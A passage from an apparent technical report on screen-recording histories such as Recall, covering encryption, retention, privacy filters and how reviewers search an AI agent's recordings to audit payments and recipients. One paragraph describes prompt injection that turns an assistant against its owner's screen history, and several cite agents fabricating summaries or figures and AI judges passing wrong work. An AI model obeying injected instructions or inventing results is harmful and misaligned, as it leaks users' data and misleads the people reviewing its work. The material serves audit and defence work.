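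Recall's benefits are harder to measure than either side suggests. Microsoft advertised that Recall could cut the time to find and reopen a PowerPoint presentation by up to 70%. That figure comes from a Microsoft-commissioned test that compared a pre-release version with manual searching on a Windows 10 PC. The test doesn't show how much of that time a good file search would have saved without recording the screen.

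Microsoft's case is strongest on stolen files, because the redesign addresses the flaw that Total Recall exposed and makes a thief's task much harder. The critics are more persuasive about the risk from people who can sign in, the recording of people who never agreed to it, and what Microsoft might do later. Sahib credits Microsoft with several real improvements but still blocks the feature. Tiwari and Whittaker attribute those improvements to public outrage backed by technical evidence, and want protection for researchers who look for weaknesses in such systems.

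### Who holds the keys

Recall gives control of the keys to the person who uses the PC, which suits a personal history but is a poor fit for a recording of an agent's work. A person has to set up Recall and open it, because an agent has no face or fingerprint to scan. If the agent works in an employee's account, an auditor needs that employee to sign in. The employee can also delete any snapshot, including one that shows a mistaken instruction to the agent.

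A company can avoid this conflict with public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt data and a different one to decrypt it. The recorder on the agent's PC holds only the encrypting key, so it can add frames but can't read them back once it has cleared them from memory. The reviewers keep the decrypting key on another machine or in a hardware device. Malware on the agent's PC can then capture new frames while it is running, but neither it nor the agent can open the old ones.

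The recorder can't search a history it can't decrypt, so the reviewers' machine has to hold the index. That machine becomes the most valuable target and needs stronger protection than the agent's PC. The company also needs a spare copy of the decryption key, since losing the only copy would make every recording unreadable. It can split the spare into two parts and give them to different people, so neither can open the history alone.

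To guard against deletion, the recorder should send the encrypted frames promptly to storage where the agent's account can add files but not change or remove them. If the recorder uploads only once a day, an intruder has up to a day to destroy the local copies.

### Who may search

A company can give a reviewer access to a machine without giving access to its whole history. A reviewer investigating one disputed payment, for example, may need only two days of frames from the payment application and the e-mail program. The company can grant access to those frames and require a second person's approval for anything more.

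The search program has to apply these limits before it looks for matches. If it searches everything and then hides the forbidden frames, the number of results can still reveal private information. A reviewer who types a colleague's name and "diagnosis" and sees "3 results hidden" has learned something private without opening a frame. Suggested search terms can also leak information if the program takes them from the full index.

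AI assistants need limits too. screenpipe and LUCI Desktop let assistants or agents query the history, and an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or e-mail that an assistant reads. If the assistant follows them, it could use the access the owner gave it to search for account numbers for the attacker. Restricting the assistant to a short period and a few applications reduces what it could disclose. Requiring the owner to approve each search offers more protection, though people who see frequent requests may start to approve them without reading them.

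### How long the data lasts

The table shows how many times more days of activity an intruder sees if the PC stores a history than if the intruder can only record the screen after breaking in. Each value is 1 + T/m, assuming that the owner uses the PC the same amount every day.

| History kept | Intruder found after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
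| 30 days | 31 times | 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 90 days | 91 times | 14 times | 4 times |
| 180 days | 181 times | 27 times | 7 times |

For personal use, a short history may provide much of the benefit. Hu and Lee (2020) tested ScreenTrack, a program that takes screenshots at regular intervals and plays them back as a time-lapse video. It keeps the screenshots for a limited number of days, and users find things by looking through them. In a laboratory study, it made participants 35.9% more productive on average at finding web pages they had seen. In a second study, people returned to a task after at least 48 hours, and ScreenTrack helped them reopen their documents and recover the context. These studies show that a recorder can be useful without keeping months of data, but they tested short gaps, so they don't show how often people need something from three months ago.

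A company reviewing payments can't choose such a short period if suppliers may take 60 days to complain. It can reduce the risk by running the agent on a separate PC or in a separate account where nobody reads personal e-mail. It can then keep the agent's frames for 90 days and employees' own histories for a week. When a dispute begins, the company can copy the relevant frames to a case file and let the rest expire on schedule.

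Deleting a frame also has to remove its text, its embeddings and any copies in backups. If the text remains, it can still appear in search results after the picture is gone. Even after a program deletes the text, SQLite can leave it in unused parts of the database file until new data overwrites it. SQLite has a setting that erases deleted data, and FTS5 has a separate one for the full-text index, so a builder should check both. Encrypting each day's frames and text with a different key simplifies expiry, because destroying that day's key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups.

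### Whether searches are logged

A search log can reveal a reviewer's misuse of the history but won't prevent it. For each search, the program should save the person's identity, the time, the query and the frames they opened. The query alone isn't enough, since someone can search for an innocent word and then scroll through a whole afternoon of a colleague's recordings. The program should also log exports and deletions.

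The people who can search should not be able to edit the log. If the log is in the same database as the history, an intruder with full access can read the frames and then erase the record of it. Sending each entry to another machine immediately keeps the intruder from erasing it. The company can then check the log for unusual patterns, such as a reviewer assigned to one payment who searches for fifty employees' names.

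The queries are also sensitive, because they may contain account numbers or reveal that the company suspects a particular employee. The log therefore needs its own access limits and expiry date. It should expire later than the history so that the company can still investigate a search after the frames are deleted.

On a personal PC, a log of when the history was opened and what was searched for could show the owner that a partner has been using the PIN. But an abusive partner could read the same log and learn that the victim had searched for a lawyer or a shelter. Showing only the times would be safer, though an abuser could still learn that the victim had opened the history.

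For reviews of an agent's work, the log should also keep searches that found nothing, along with the period searched and the index version. If a reviewer reports that no payment of 2,380 appeared, a second person can then repeat the same search and check whether the reviewer had permission to see the frames where the payment would have been.

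## Keeping sensitive content out of the history

Leaving sensitive content out of the history protects people even when encryption and sign-in checks fail, because nobody can steal a frame that the recorder never saved or open it with a borrowed PIN. It can also remove evidence, because a reviewer may need an account number that the privacy filter is meant to exclude.

A recorder can exclude content at several stages, and the later ones tend to leave more behind.

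| Means of exclusion | When it acts | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| App or website list | Before the frame is saved | The site's name in a tab, or its content inside another page |
| Private browsing | Before the frame is saved | Anything the user opens in another program |
| Automatic detection | After capture, before saving | Anything the detector fails to recognise |
| Redaction | After capture, before or after saving | The picture, text or embeddings, if the program changes only some of them |
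| Deletion | After saving | Index entries, embeddings, backups and exported copies, unless the program removes them too |

If the recorder rejects a frame before indexing it, the image, text and embeddings all stay off the disk. But the exclusion rule has to cover everything the recorder collects. The 2024 preview of Recall logged window titles separately from its snapshots, so a rule that blocked only snapshots could still have left a title such as "Invoice from Mill Parts" in the history. The rule also has to cover accessibility text if the recorder collects it.

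### App lists, website lists and private browsing

Recall users can exclude any installed app, and on Enterprise and Education editions of Windows an administrator can exclude more apps. Excluding a bank's main web address also excludes its subdomains and account pages, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Website exclusions work in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera. Someone who uses another browser may have to exclude the whole browser.

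The list applies only to the active tab. An excluded site's name can still appear among the open tabs or in the browser's history, and its content can appear inside another site, for example when a news article embeds a social media post.

Recall also skips some remote desktop programs by default, including Microsoft's Remote Desktop Connection. If an employee uses that program to watch an agent work on a virtual machine, Recall on the employee's PC doesn't save any of the session.

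A list of exclusions works only if someone adds each app before it shows anything private. A list of apps to record leaves out any app the owner forgets to add. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that takes no automatic screenshots and relies on users to add content by hand. Context Vault wouldn't have helped the conference organiser, who had no reason on Tuesday to save a sentence about seating. A list of permitted apps is practical for an agent with its own PC, though, because the company knows which programs the agent needs.

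When the user opens a private window, the browser marks it as private by calling a Windows function named SetInputScope, and Recall leaves the window out of its history. Microsoft restricts this to programs registered to open web links. The mark covers only the browser window, so if someone downloads a bank statement there and opens it in a separate PDF reader, Recall can save it.

### Automatic detection

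Recall's sensitive-information filter is on by default and runs on the PC. When the filter detects sensitive information in a snapshot, Recall doesn't save the snapshot. Microsoft lists more than 100 types of information that the filter covers, mostly passwords, access keys, card numbers, national identity numbers, tax numbers and bank account numbers. The list doesn't include account balances, diagnoses or private messages.

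Detectors of this kind typically look for a pattern of digits, check it arithmetically where they can, and look for related words nearby. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers fail the check. American bank account numbers vary in length and have no standard check digit, so a detector needs nearby words such as "account number" to tell one from an order number.

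If the detector depends on OCR, one misread digit makes a real card number fail the arithmetic check, and the detector may let the frame through with the number still legible in the picture.

Technology journalist Avram Piltch tested Recall's filter twice. Tom's Hardware published the first test in December 2024 as *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The Register published the second on 1 August 2025, according to BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025). The 2025 results below come from Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* and PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*.

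| Test | On the screen | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Card number, username and password in Notepad, beside the words "Capital One Visa" | Yes |
| 2024 | Loan application in PDF with a name, date of birth and Social Security number | Yes |
| 2024 | Home-made web form asking for a credit card number | Yes |
| 2024 | Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | No |
| 2025 | Bank account and routing numbers | No |
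| 2025 | Bank balance and deposits | Yes |
| 2025 | Word document labelled "My SS#" | No |
| 2025 | The same document labelled "Soc. #" | Yes |
| 2025 | List of usernames and passwords without labels | Yes |

Invented card numbers can't explain the misses in the 2024 test. Piltch made up most of the details, and a detector could reasonably ignore a card number that failed the arithmetic check, but he got the same results with a real card of his own. The 2025 results suggest that the filter depended heavily on labels. PC Gamer reported that it usually worked when words like "password" or "pay" were on screen.

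When Tom's Hardware asked for comment, Microsoft pointed to a blog post in which it promised to keep improving the filter, asked users to report anything the filter missed, and encouraged them to share anonymously which apps and sites they had excluded. By the 2025 test, the filter was excluding most Social Security numbers but still missed some that a person would recognise at once.

One journalist ran both tests and chose cases likely to expose gaps, so the results don't give a miss rate. Microsoft may also have improved the filter since August 2025. A company can test its own version by planting strings, as described earlier, provided the invented card numbers pass the arithmetic check. Some of the strings should have no label, and some should be inside pictures.

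Organisations can connect Recall to data loss prevention software, which enforces rules about where confidential information may go. So far, Recall supports only Microsoft's own product, Purview. Purview can remove just the window that contains sensitive material and keep the rest of the snapshot. Of the two settings, "Block" leaves the content out, and "Audit only" keeps it and logs the event. On a PC used only by an agent, "Audit only" may suit a reviewer better, though the ordinary sensitive-information filter, if turned on, could still drop the whole snapshot.

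### Redaction and deletion

Redaction removes part of a frame and keeps the rest. To redact an account number, the program has to cover it in the picture, delete it from the OCR text and the accessibility text, and recompute the embeddings from what is left. The old embeddings may still carry information about the number.

The program should cover digits with a solid block. Blurring them is risky because each position has only ten possibilities, and anyone who knows the font can blur all ten digits the same way and compare them with the recording. Frames are also easier to redact before they become part of a video.

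Repeated frames make redaction harder because the program has to catch every copy of a number. If an account number appears in ten saved frames and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one frame still shows it. When the program finds a number, it can reduce this risk by checking the same place in neighbouring frames for the same digits.

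The program should replace the number in the text with a marker such as "[account number removed]" rather than delete it. Suppose the screen showed "pay ES91 2100 0418 4502 0005 1332 before Friday". If the program deletes the number, the index contains "pay before Friday", a phrase that never appeared. With a marker, the reviewer can also search for every frame where something was removed, and can see that an empty result might be due to the filter.

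Recall users can't rely on a new filter to remove snapshots that Recall has already saved. They can delete a single snapshot, or all the snapshots that contain a particular app or website, and Recall shows how many it will delete. Microsoft's instructions for deleting snapshots don't mention the text or embeddings made from them. To check whether the text is still searchable, a user could display an invented word, delete the snapshot and search for the word. Even if the search finds nothing, the text could still be on the disk.

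### How Signal, Brave and AdGuard blocked Recall

On 21 May 2025, Signal added a setting called "Screen security" to its Windows 11 application and turned it on by default. The setting uses a flag designed for copy-protected films, which makes Windows leave a window's contents out of every screenshot. jlund argued that Signal had no better option, because Recall left out private browsing windows but gave developers of messaging apps no equivalent way to exclude theirs.

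The flag also blocks screenshots people want, such as one of a threatening Signal message to keep as evidence. jlund warned that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision may not work properly. Users can turn the setting off after confirming a warning, but someone whose magnifier is affected then has to choose between reading messages comfortably and keeping them out of Recall.

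The flag also prevents AI agents that work from screenshots from reading a protected window, and anyone who reviews those screenshots later can't read it either. This will matter more if business software adopts similar protection. Vivek (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants to stop screenshot leaks, one Edge tab at a time* that Microsoft was updating its Edge browser to block captures of sensitive PDFs, initially for enterprise accounts. If an invoice had that protection, an agent might need another way to get the invoice's contents.

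Windows has two versions of the flag. One makes the protected window appear blank in a screenshot, and the other leaves the window out, so the screenshot shows whatever is behind it. The blank window is better for a reviewer because it reveals that the recorder missed something. Neither version fully protects against recorders that collect accessibility text, since that text doesn't come from the screenshot.

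Brave announced its own block in July 2025. Its browser marks every tab as private with the SetInputScope function, according to TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025). Sahib wrote that a person's entire browsing history was at stake. Ordinary screenshots still work, and users who want Recall can turn it back on in Brave's settings. Signal couldn't easily copy this approach because Windows accepts the private mark only from programs that can open web links.

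The ad-blocking company AdGuard went further and added a switch to its Windows program that disables Recall for every app. The switch comes on automatically when a user enables AdGuard's Tracking Protection, which could surprise someone who wanted less tracking but liked Recall. In *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, AdGuard objected that a PIN was enough to open the history, that banking details could get past the filter, and that Microsoft hadn't earned the trust Recall required. Anyone who wants to keep existing snapshots may want to check first whether the switch uses the Windows policy that deletes them.

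Of the three methods, only Signal's also keeps the app's window out of screenshots taken by other programs. Brave's works only against recorders that skip content marked private, and AdGuard's works only against Recall.

### People on the other side of the conversation

AdGuard pointed out that even messages set to disappear can survive in the recipient's history. If a sender chooses a one-day limit and the recipient's recorder keeps frames for 90 days, the limit is in effect 90 days, and the sender doesn't get notified.

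Signal's setting also protects the people its user talks to. When Ana turns it on, it keeps Ben's messages out of the history on her PC. But as Signal's *Screen Security* explains, it doesn't keep her messages out of the history on Ben's PC. For that she depends on Ben's settings, which is a good reason for Signal to turn the protection on for everyone by default.

Messages to large groups are harder to protect. If each member has a 2% chance of recording their screen, a message to a group of 20 has about a 32% chance of being recorded by at least one of the other 19. The sender can't calculate the real figure, because none of the apps shows who is recording.

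A recorder's designers could exclude messaging and video-call apps unless the user adds them. This protects other people but makes the recorder less useful to the user, who may have bought it to find things said in chats. As a compromise, messaging apps could notify the recorder when a message expires, so that it can delete the matching frames, text and embeddings. The user could still photograph the screen, but would have to choose to do so, whereas a recorder copies every conversation automatically.

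The same problem arises when an agent reads a company's e-mail. Customers and suppliers expect the company to keep their messages, but they may not expect it to keep dozens of searchable pictures of each one. The company should tell them about the recording and record only the mailboxes the agent needs.

### When a filter removes evidence of a payment

Suppose an agent pays Mill Parts 1,250.00, and the payment form shows the supplier's name, the amount and a Spanish IBAN (international bank account number), ES91 2100 0418 4502 0005 1332. Recall's filter is meant to detect IBANs. If it works, Recall drops the whole snapshot, so the reviewer loses the name and amount as well as the account number.

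The invoice may also be missing from the history, because it probably shows the same IBAN, and Recall also checks for the VAT numbers of several European countries. The history may include the full hour in which the agent looked up delivery times but omit the two minutes in which it paid the supplier. A reviewer who didn't know about the filter could conclude that the payment never happened.

The gaps are also inconsistent. The list includes American, Canadian and Australian bank account numbers but not British ones in their domestic format, so Recall might save a payment if the page shows that format but drop the same payment if it shows the IBAN. In Piltch's 2025 test, Recall saved balances and deposits but left out the account numbers, which is an awkward combination for a reviewer.

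Turning the filter off keeps the evidence, but it also keeps every password and card number the agent uses. A recorder built for reviewing agents can instead keep the frame and redact only the account number, in one of three ways.

#### Full removal

The program replaces the number with a marker. The reviewer can still find the payment by name or amount, but can't tell whether the money went to Mill Parts or to a fraudster who used its name on a fake invoice. Full removal suits passwords, which a reviewer almost never needs to see.

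#### Partial masking

The program keeps a few characters of the account number visible, usually the last four. If the digits are evenly spread, a different account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the supplier's. The last four digits are therefore enough to catch most wrong accounts, but a company with 500 suppliers can expect about 12 pairs of accounts that share them. A reader also can't detect a mistake in one of the hidden digits from the visible ones.

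Also keeping the first four characters of an IBAN solves much of this. The number above becomes ES91 … 1332. The 91 is a pair of check digits calculated from the rest of the IBAN, and changing any one other digit always changes them. The chance that another valid Spanish account matches all the visible characters falls to about 1 in 970,000.

#### Keyed hash

A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly turn back. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret key. HMAC is a standard method:

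code = HMAC(key, ES9121000418450200051332)

The same account number and key always give the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different code. To search, the reviewer enters the account number from the supplier's contract. The program removes the spaces, computes the code and finds the frames that contain it. The reviewer can also group payments by code and notice that Mill Parts was paid into two accounts, without knowing either number.

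The key is essential because account numbers are short enough to guess. A British account number has eight digits, so if a thief knows the branch, there are only 100 million possibilities. A modern graphics card can try about a billion a second, so it would finish in a tenth of a second. A Spanish IBAN at a known branch has ten billion possibilities, which would take ten seconds. A long random key prevents this unless it leaks along with the codes.

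A deliberately slow hash helps only somewhat. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, 100 million guesses take 116 days on one processor core but less than three hours on a thousand. Storing the last four digits beside the code cuts the possibilities from 100 million to 10,000.

If the recorder computes the codes for new frames itself, it needs the key, and malware on the agent's PC could steal it. A safer design is for the recorder to encrypt each account number and send it to the reviewers' machine, which computes the code and then discards the number. The company also has to limit and log searches, because anyone who can search can test guesses without the key. For example, a curious reviewer could enter colleagues' account numbers one by one to see who had been paid.

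OCR errors are a bigger problem for hashes than for ordinary text because fuzzy matching doesn't work on hashes, so one misread character makes the search miss the frame. For an IBAN, the program can catch most misreadings by verifying the check digits before it computes the hash. It can then run OCR on the image again or try swapping characters that are often confused. Using accessibility text, where the application supplies it, avoids the problem.

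| | Full removal | Partial masking | Keyed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the index holds | A marker | ES91 … 1332 | A code |
| Search by full account number | Impossible | Finds every account with the same visible characters | Finds only that account |
| Effect of one misread digit | None on the marker | Matters only if the digit is visible | Search misses the frame |
| If the index and any key leak | Account number stays hidden | Thief sees part of the number | Thief can guess short numbers |

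For account numbers, a company can combine the code with a marker in the text and a solid block over the digits in the picture. A reviewer can then check a known account without seeing any others. Because the reviewer can't check the OCR against the hidden digits, the company may want to keep the original payment frames in a separate encrypted store that opens only with a second person's approval. Those originals need the same expiry date as the rest of the agent's history, or readable account numbers could remain after the redacted copies are deleted.

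## Searching an agent's recording for a value, recipient or amount

A reviewer can search only the frames that the recorder captured, the OCR software could read, and the privacy filter didn't block. Even with a complete history, a search can miss the agent's mistake, because the reviewer usually searches for what the agent should have entered, and a frame showing a different value won't match.

### A search procedure

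Companies that record employees' screens can already buy most of the tools a reviewer needs. Teramind's *OCR* describes a search of recorded sessions for text that contains a given phrase or matches a regular expression (a pattern such as four letters followed by twelve digits). The reviewer can filter the results by date, computer and application. Each result shows the time and a snippet of the surrounding text, and links to a screenshot with the match highlighted and to the session recording.

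With similar tools, a reviewer can check an agent's work in six steps:

1. Write down the question. "Did the payments go well?" gives the reviewer nothing to search for. "How much did the agent pay Mill Parts on Tuesday, and into which account?" names a supplier, a date and two fields to read.
2. List the ways the screen might show the value. An amount could appear as 1,250.00, 1250, USD 1,250 or 1.250,00, and a supplier under its trading name or its legal name. An index with a separate field for amounts makes much of this list unnecessary.
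3. Search for each exact string, starting with the rarest. An invoice number usually returns fewer frames than an amount.
4. Widen the search to the supplier or recipient, then to the label beside the field, such as "Amount" or "Pay to". Do this even if step 3 found something, because the match may be on the invoice and not on the payment.
5. Group the hits. Put frames from the same window together if they are less than about ten seconds apart, but start a new group when a reference number changes. Otherwise two quick payments to one supplier can look like one.
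6. Open the frames before and after each group. The earlier ones may show where the agent got the value, and the later ones may show a correction or an error message.

The first step matters because faulty work can look complete. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested AI judges on recordings of people doing computer tasks. They paired some recordings with the right instruction and others with the instruction for a closely related task. When they withheld the instructions, the model Qwen 3.6 27B rated 98.9% of the recordings in both groups as successful. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an AI judge that can't open evidence until it has written a plan. A human reviewer could follow the same rule.

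A frame or two on either side is rarely enough for the last step. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents to the action that caused the failure. The error became evident a median of 17 steps after that action. If each step takes four seconds, that is 68 seconds, or 34 frames at one frame every two seconds.

*VeriCUA* treats a frame from before a click as a sign of what the agent intended, and accepts only later frames as evidence of the result. A filled-in payment form therefore shows what the agent was about to pay, but not whether the payment went through. VeriCUA also looks for evidence both for and against a conclusion. A reviewer who finds a payment can do the same by searching the rest of the recording for the supplier's name with "cancelled" or "refund".

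### A constructed example

In this invented example, an agent pays 30 invoices in 90 minutes while a recorder saves a frame every two seconds, 2,700 in all. The company owes Mill Parts $1,250.00, but the agent enters $12,500.00. The OCR engine reads every frame correctly, and no other invoice or payment has either amount.

The agent spends three minutes on each invoice and reaches the twelfth, from Mill Parts, at frame 991. It keeps the invoice open for 40 seconds, then switches to the payment form and selects the supplier. The supplier's name stays on the form for 31 frames, and the wrong amount appears in the last 22 of them. A confirmation then shows both the name and the amount for six seconds, or three frames.

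| Search | Frames found | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250.00 | 20 | The invoice |
| Mill Parts | 54 | The invoice, the payment form and the confirmation |
| 12,500.00 | 25 | The payment form and the confirmation |

A search for 1,250.00 returns 20 frames that show what the company owed, not what the agent paid. Because the supplier and amount are right and the time is roughly right, a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent paid correctly. Better OCR wouldn't help, because the number was never on the payment form.

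The third search finds the mistake, but the reviewer would have to know the wrong amount already. If the form had shown the amount as 12500, without a comma, a "contains" search for 1250 would have found it by luck.

Searching for the supplier works because the agent got that part right. The reviewer sees three groups of frames, opens one from each and compares the amounts. The same approach works for other errors, so if the agent may have paid the wrong supplier, the reviewer can search for the invoice number or the amount.

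Searching for the expected amount is more useful if the reviewer searches only the payment application. That search finds the correct amounts for the other 29 suppliers but returns no results for 1,250.00. In a real recording, a misread digit could also cause an empty result, so the reviewer would still have to open the form.

Fuzzy matching is an unreliable way to find wrong values. When Tambi and colleagues tested agents on scanned Treasury records, more than a quarter of the agents' wrong numbers differed from the right one by a single digit. A search that tolerates one wrong digit would miss most of the other wrong numbers.

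### Listing every amount

Searching by supplier is practical when someone has already complained about one payment. To check all 30, it is quicker to extract every amount that appeared near a payment label and read the list.

The program can look for amounts with a regular expression such as `[0-9][0-9,]*\.[0-9]{2}`, which matches a digit, any number of digits and commas, a full stop and two more digits. It finds both 12,500.00 and 12500.00. A full-text index usually can't look up such a pattern directly, but the program can scan all the text instead, because 2,700 frames at 2,000 characters each come to only about 5 MB.

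Next, the program keeps the amounts closest to labels such as "Amount" or "Total paid" in the payment application, which removes most balances, taxes and prices. It should measure closeness on the screen if the index has coordinates, because OCR can put a label and its value far apart in the text. After grouping, the list has one row for each payment. Three of the 30 rows might look like this:

| Time into the recording | Supplier | Amount on payment form | Amount on invoice |
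|---|---|---|---|
| 31 min | Harlow Print | 480.00 | 480.00 |
| 34 min | Mill Parts | 12,500.00 | 1,250.00 |
| 37 min | Denby Freight | 2,115.60 | 2,115.60 |

The reviewer doesn't have to guess what the agent typed, because the list includes the wrong amount along with the right ones. Counting the rows also shows whether the search missed a payment, which a search for a single value doesn't show. If there are only 29 rows, one payment is missing, and the reviewer can look for the supplier with no row.

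*EVIDENT* (2026) uses a similar method with an AI judge. The judge first lists the text, prices and dates visible in an agent's screenshots. It must not yet compare them with the agent's answer or decide whether the task succeeded. A reviewer can do the same by filling in the payment column before looking at the invoices, which makes them less likely to mistake a blurred number for the one they expect.

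The totals provide another check. In the example, the agent paid $11,250 too much. When someone enters ten times the right amount, the excess is nine times the right amount, and 11,250 divided by 9 is 1,250, which points to Mill Parts. This works only if there is a single error of that kind. If the agent had swapped the amounts for two suppliers, the total would still be correct.

The pattern misses 12,500 without cents, German-style amounts, and amounts in forms that use a label the reviewer didn't think of. A first search of a few payments without the label filter shows which formats and labels the application uses.

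#### Payments that match the expected amount

A payment can be wrong even when its amount looks right. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 model configurations 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, 55 of them mainly because of a duplicate payment and another 55 mainly because of a price above the seller's listed price. The authors checked payment records, not screen recordings. They work for BlockRun, which operates the service they used to run the models.

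When an agent makes the same payment twice, both payments show the expected amount, so every frame a search returns looks correct. A list of payments is more likely to reveal the duplicate, because it shows the same supplier and amount twice and has, for example, 31 rows instead of the expected 30.

An inflated price is harder to catch because the payment may match the seller's bill. The reviewer also needs the price list or the contract.

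Checking the agent's spending against its budget can miss both errors. In one task with a budget of $0.024, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller twice for the same document but spent only $0.013 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the document from another seller, and passed after spending $0.022.

### Tracing a wrong value to its source

Once the reviewer has found the wrong value, searching for it can show where it came from. In the constructed example, 12,500.00 first appears in the payment form, which suggests the agent introduced the error there. If the number had first appeared in an e-mail, the sender might have made a mistake or tried to defraud the company.

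Sometimes the search finds no source. In one run described by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document in an e-mail. It never opened the document, but wrote a summary anyway, with a deadline of June 26. A search of that recording for "June 26" would probably find only the e-mail. Tambi and colleagues also saw this behaviour in Grok. In about half of its failures, the figures in its reply appeared in nothing it had read.

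If a search doesn't find the source of a value, the agent may have made the value up, but it may also have calculated a total, or the OCR may have misread the number on the original page. The reviewer should look at what the agent had open just before it entered the value.

Finding a source doesn't prove that the value is right either. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that had to report wages from a 2024 tax return but opened the 2023 return listed on the same page. A wage copied from that return would match the text on the screen but be for the wrong year, so the reviewer has to read the source's heading as well as the number.

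Small numbers are hard to search for. In a different task, the same agent had to order one trophy for each award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. The number ten may not have appeared on the page, and a search for "9" would also return dates, prices and page numbers. A search for "Quantity" or the shop's name would be a better way to find the order, but the reviewer would then have to count the categories.

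### Recipients

A payment form usually shows the amount. The recipient is harder to check because the screen may show only a name, which may belong to more than one person or address.

#### Display names

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to send a sales report to a colleague. The inbox contains two messages under the colleague's name, one from an address outside the company. An agent without special protection sent the report to the outside address.

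A search for the colleague's name would find both messages and the reply, with nothing to tell them apart. The reviewer needs the address, which many mail programs hide until someone opens the recipient's details. If the agent never opened them, OCR may have no address to read. Accessibility text may include the hidden address, so the reviewer should search both the OCR text and the accessibility text if the recorder keeps them. If neither contains the address, the reviewer should mark it as unknown and check the sent message itself.

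The program can review many messages at once by extracting every e-mail address near "To", "Cc" or "Bcc" and removing those at approved companies. This finds recipients the reviewer would not have thought to search for.

#### Autocomplete

Suppose the agent types "ana" into the recipient field, and the mail program suggests Ana Ruiz at a supplier, mill-parts.example, and another Ana Ruiz at a private address. The recorder saves a frame showing both suggestions. A search for the supplier's address finds that frame even if the agent chose the private address.

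*StreamEmbed* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OCR text leaves out information that only the picture contains, such as which option is selected. The reviewer should look for the highlighted suggestion, then check the recipient field in the following frames. A recorder that captures a frame every two seconds may miss the list of suggestions, so the last frame before the agent sends the message matters most.

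#### Shortened text

In a narrow column, the supplier's address might appear as "ana.ruiz@mill-pa…", and a search of the OCR text for the full address would fail. The reviewer can search for the beginning of the address instead. But an address at another domain that starts with "mill-pa" could look the same, so the match doesn't confirm the recipient. A field that shows "Ana Ruiz and 3 others" is worse, because it doesn't show the other three recipients' names or addresses.

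Software that processes the history can shorten text too. To keep accessibility text manageable, VeriCUA cuts the name of each screen element to 110 characters. Four addresses as long as ana.ruiz@mill-parts.example, separated by commas and spaces, take up 114, so VeriCUA would cut off the end of the fourth. A search tool for recipients should keep the full text of address fields.

#### Two people with one name

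*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested what happens when two customers of a shop have the same name and zip code. When the agent's lookup tool returned only the first match, the agent used the wrong account in about one in four conversations. The screen could show the right name and zip code throughout such a mistake, so a reviewer has to search for something that differs between the two customers, such as the street or customer number.

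Agents may also use their own rules to choose between contacts with the same name. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent first tried to send an e-mail using names instead of addresses. It then looked up the addresses, sent the message and wrote itself a guideline for next time. If several contacts matched, it would pick one by exact name, city or most recent contact, and record the choice. If it still couldn't choose, it would ask the user. The most recent contact could easily be the wrong person, so a reviewer who finds a wrong recipient may want to check whom the agent wrote to just before.

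*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) rates opening the wrong document as low risk, sending something to the wrong person as high, and deleting the wrong record as critical. These ratings can be used to prioritize checks when there isn't time to check every recipient.

#### The wrong channel

In one AgentHorizon recording, someone completed a project in Trello and posted an update to a Slack channel for the entire staff. The instruction paired with the recording called for a different channel. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the recording successful, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

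A search for words from the update would find the right message but give no sign of a problem. The channel's name is at the top of the window, where a reviewer reading the message may not look. To catch such errors, the reviewer can search for "Send", "Post" and "Share" and write down each destination. This also finds messages the agent shouldn't have sent at all.

### Values with hundreds of hits

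The supplier's name was unusually easy to search for in the constructed example. Suppose the agent returns to the inbox for ten seconds before each payment, and an e-mail from Mill Parts is in the list every time. That adds 150 frames, bringing the total for "Mill Parts" to 204. These frames form 33 groups, and limiting the search to the payment application leaves two, the form and the confirmation.

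Filtering by application helps less when the agent makes the same payment many times, such as a $99.00 subscription for each of twelve employees. The reviewer can search for the amount together with an employee's name or an invoice number. To check whether the agent paid for everyone exactly once, it is simpler to list all the $99.00 payments and compare them with the list of employees.

A limit on the number of results can leave out the payment. One of VeriCUA's searches returns matches from at most 12 steps of a recording. In the example, the agent visits the inbox twelve times before it opens the Mill Parts invoice. A search that returned only the 12 earliest groups would show the inbox twelve times and leave out the payment.

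The program should therefore always report the total number of groups. Many tools for AI agents don't do this. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* examined the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the general-purpose tools that limited their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed. A reviewer who asks an AI assistant to search should check that its search tool reports a total.

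### Tests of text search on agents' recordings

Ko and colleagues tested search on an agent's screen history. They had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out 184 tasks on a virtual computer belonging to an invented person. They split the work into 787 smaller tasks, spread these over a 43-day calendar and saved a screenshot every five seconds, about 55,900 in all. An AI model then wrote 1,808 questions, such as what return date the person had set for a flight. The researchers also used the screen histories of two human workers.

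The scores below are the share of relevant tasks for which at least one screenshot appeared among the top ten results.

| Method | Agent | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|---|
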